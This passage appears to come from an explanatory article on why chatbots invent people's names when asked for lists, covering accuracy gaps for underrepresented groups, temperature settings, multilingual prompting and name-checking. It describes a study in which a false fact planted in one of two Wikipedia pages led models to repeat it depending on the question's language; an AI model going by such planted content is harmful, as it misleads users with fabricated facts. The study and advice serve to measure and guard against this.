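The audit also tested requests for particular kinds of people by having 22 models list 100 physicists. The share of real names was lowest when the request was for women only, for people with names perceived as Black, or for physicists with few citations. Asking for gender balance made the lists more varied but less accurate. Even a general request for diversity tended to lower accuracy.

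The records include fewer people from these groups, or less has been written about them, so a model probably runs out of real names sooner. A user who wants lesser-known singers from one province can expect the same. The figures may understate the problem, because some invented names probably passed the check. The software accepted approximate spellings and counted a name as real if it matched any physicist at all.

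Another setting, temperature, controls how randomly the software picks each token. Lowering it made lists slightly more accurate overall, but the best value ranged from 0 for some models to 1.5 for Mistral Medium 3. Many chat applications do not let users change it.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend that developers separate three steps that a chatbot normally combines in one response: proposing names, matching them to records, and finding sources. If a name then turns out to be false, people can see which step failed. Separating the steps also works for someone using a search engine.

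### Without knowledge of the local language

An English speaker looking for Sichuan opera singers can start with an English prompt adapted from the origin-aware one. They would ask the model to work out which language has the most information about these singers, think in that language, and then list up to ten. For each singer, the model should give the name in Chinese characters and pinyin, with an opera company or a recording.

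Having a name in Chinese characters lets even someone who cannot read them search for it. They can paste 赵薇, for example, into a search engine with the name of a recording and have the browser translate the results. If a page links the characters to the profession, the name is probably real. If nothing turns up, the name is unverified but not necessarily invented, and a Chinese reader could quickly settle the doubtful cases.

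A second list may add real names, but the user should request it in a new conversation. When Diskind and colleagues had a model answer in several languages within one response, the answer stayed the same after the first language 99 per cent of the time. The user can have the request translated into Chinese for the second conversation and check any new names in the same way.

### When a matched-language prompt may do harm

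The benchmarks suggest that prompting in the local language can lower accuracy if the model is weak in that language, or if most records about the place are in another language, as with Nigerian statistics. A user who cannot read the response will also miss warnings in it, such as a note that some names are uncertain.

Search adds a less obvious risk. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it with pairs of Wikipedia pages. Each model received one page in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and answered the same question in both languages. The facts were too recent for the model to have learnt in training, so it had to rely on the pages.

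When only the non-English page contained the fact, the three small models did 12 to 18 points better if the question was in that page's language. The five closed or larger models found the fact about equally well in either language.

The results changed when the researchers planted a false version of the fact in one page and left the original in the other. The models tended to give the version from whichever page was in the language of the question. When the false version was in the local-language page, GPT-5.5 gave the original answer 76.5 per cent of the time when asked in English and only 20.4 per cent when asked in the local language. When the false version was in the English page, questions in the local language got the original answer more often.

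Ki and colleagues nearly eliminated this preference in the small models with further training, but that required examples in which they already knew which page was right, and ordinary users don't know this. If a Chinese fan page credits an invented singer with a famous recording and an English page names the real one, a Chinese prompt may lead the model to repeat the fan page. Asking in both languages would at least expose the disagreement, and the user could then check what source each page gives.
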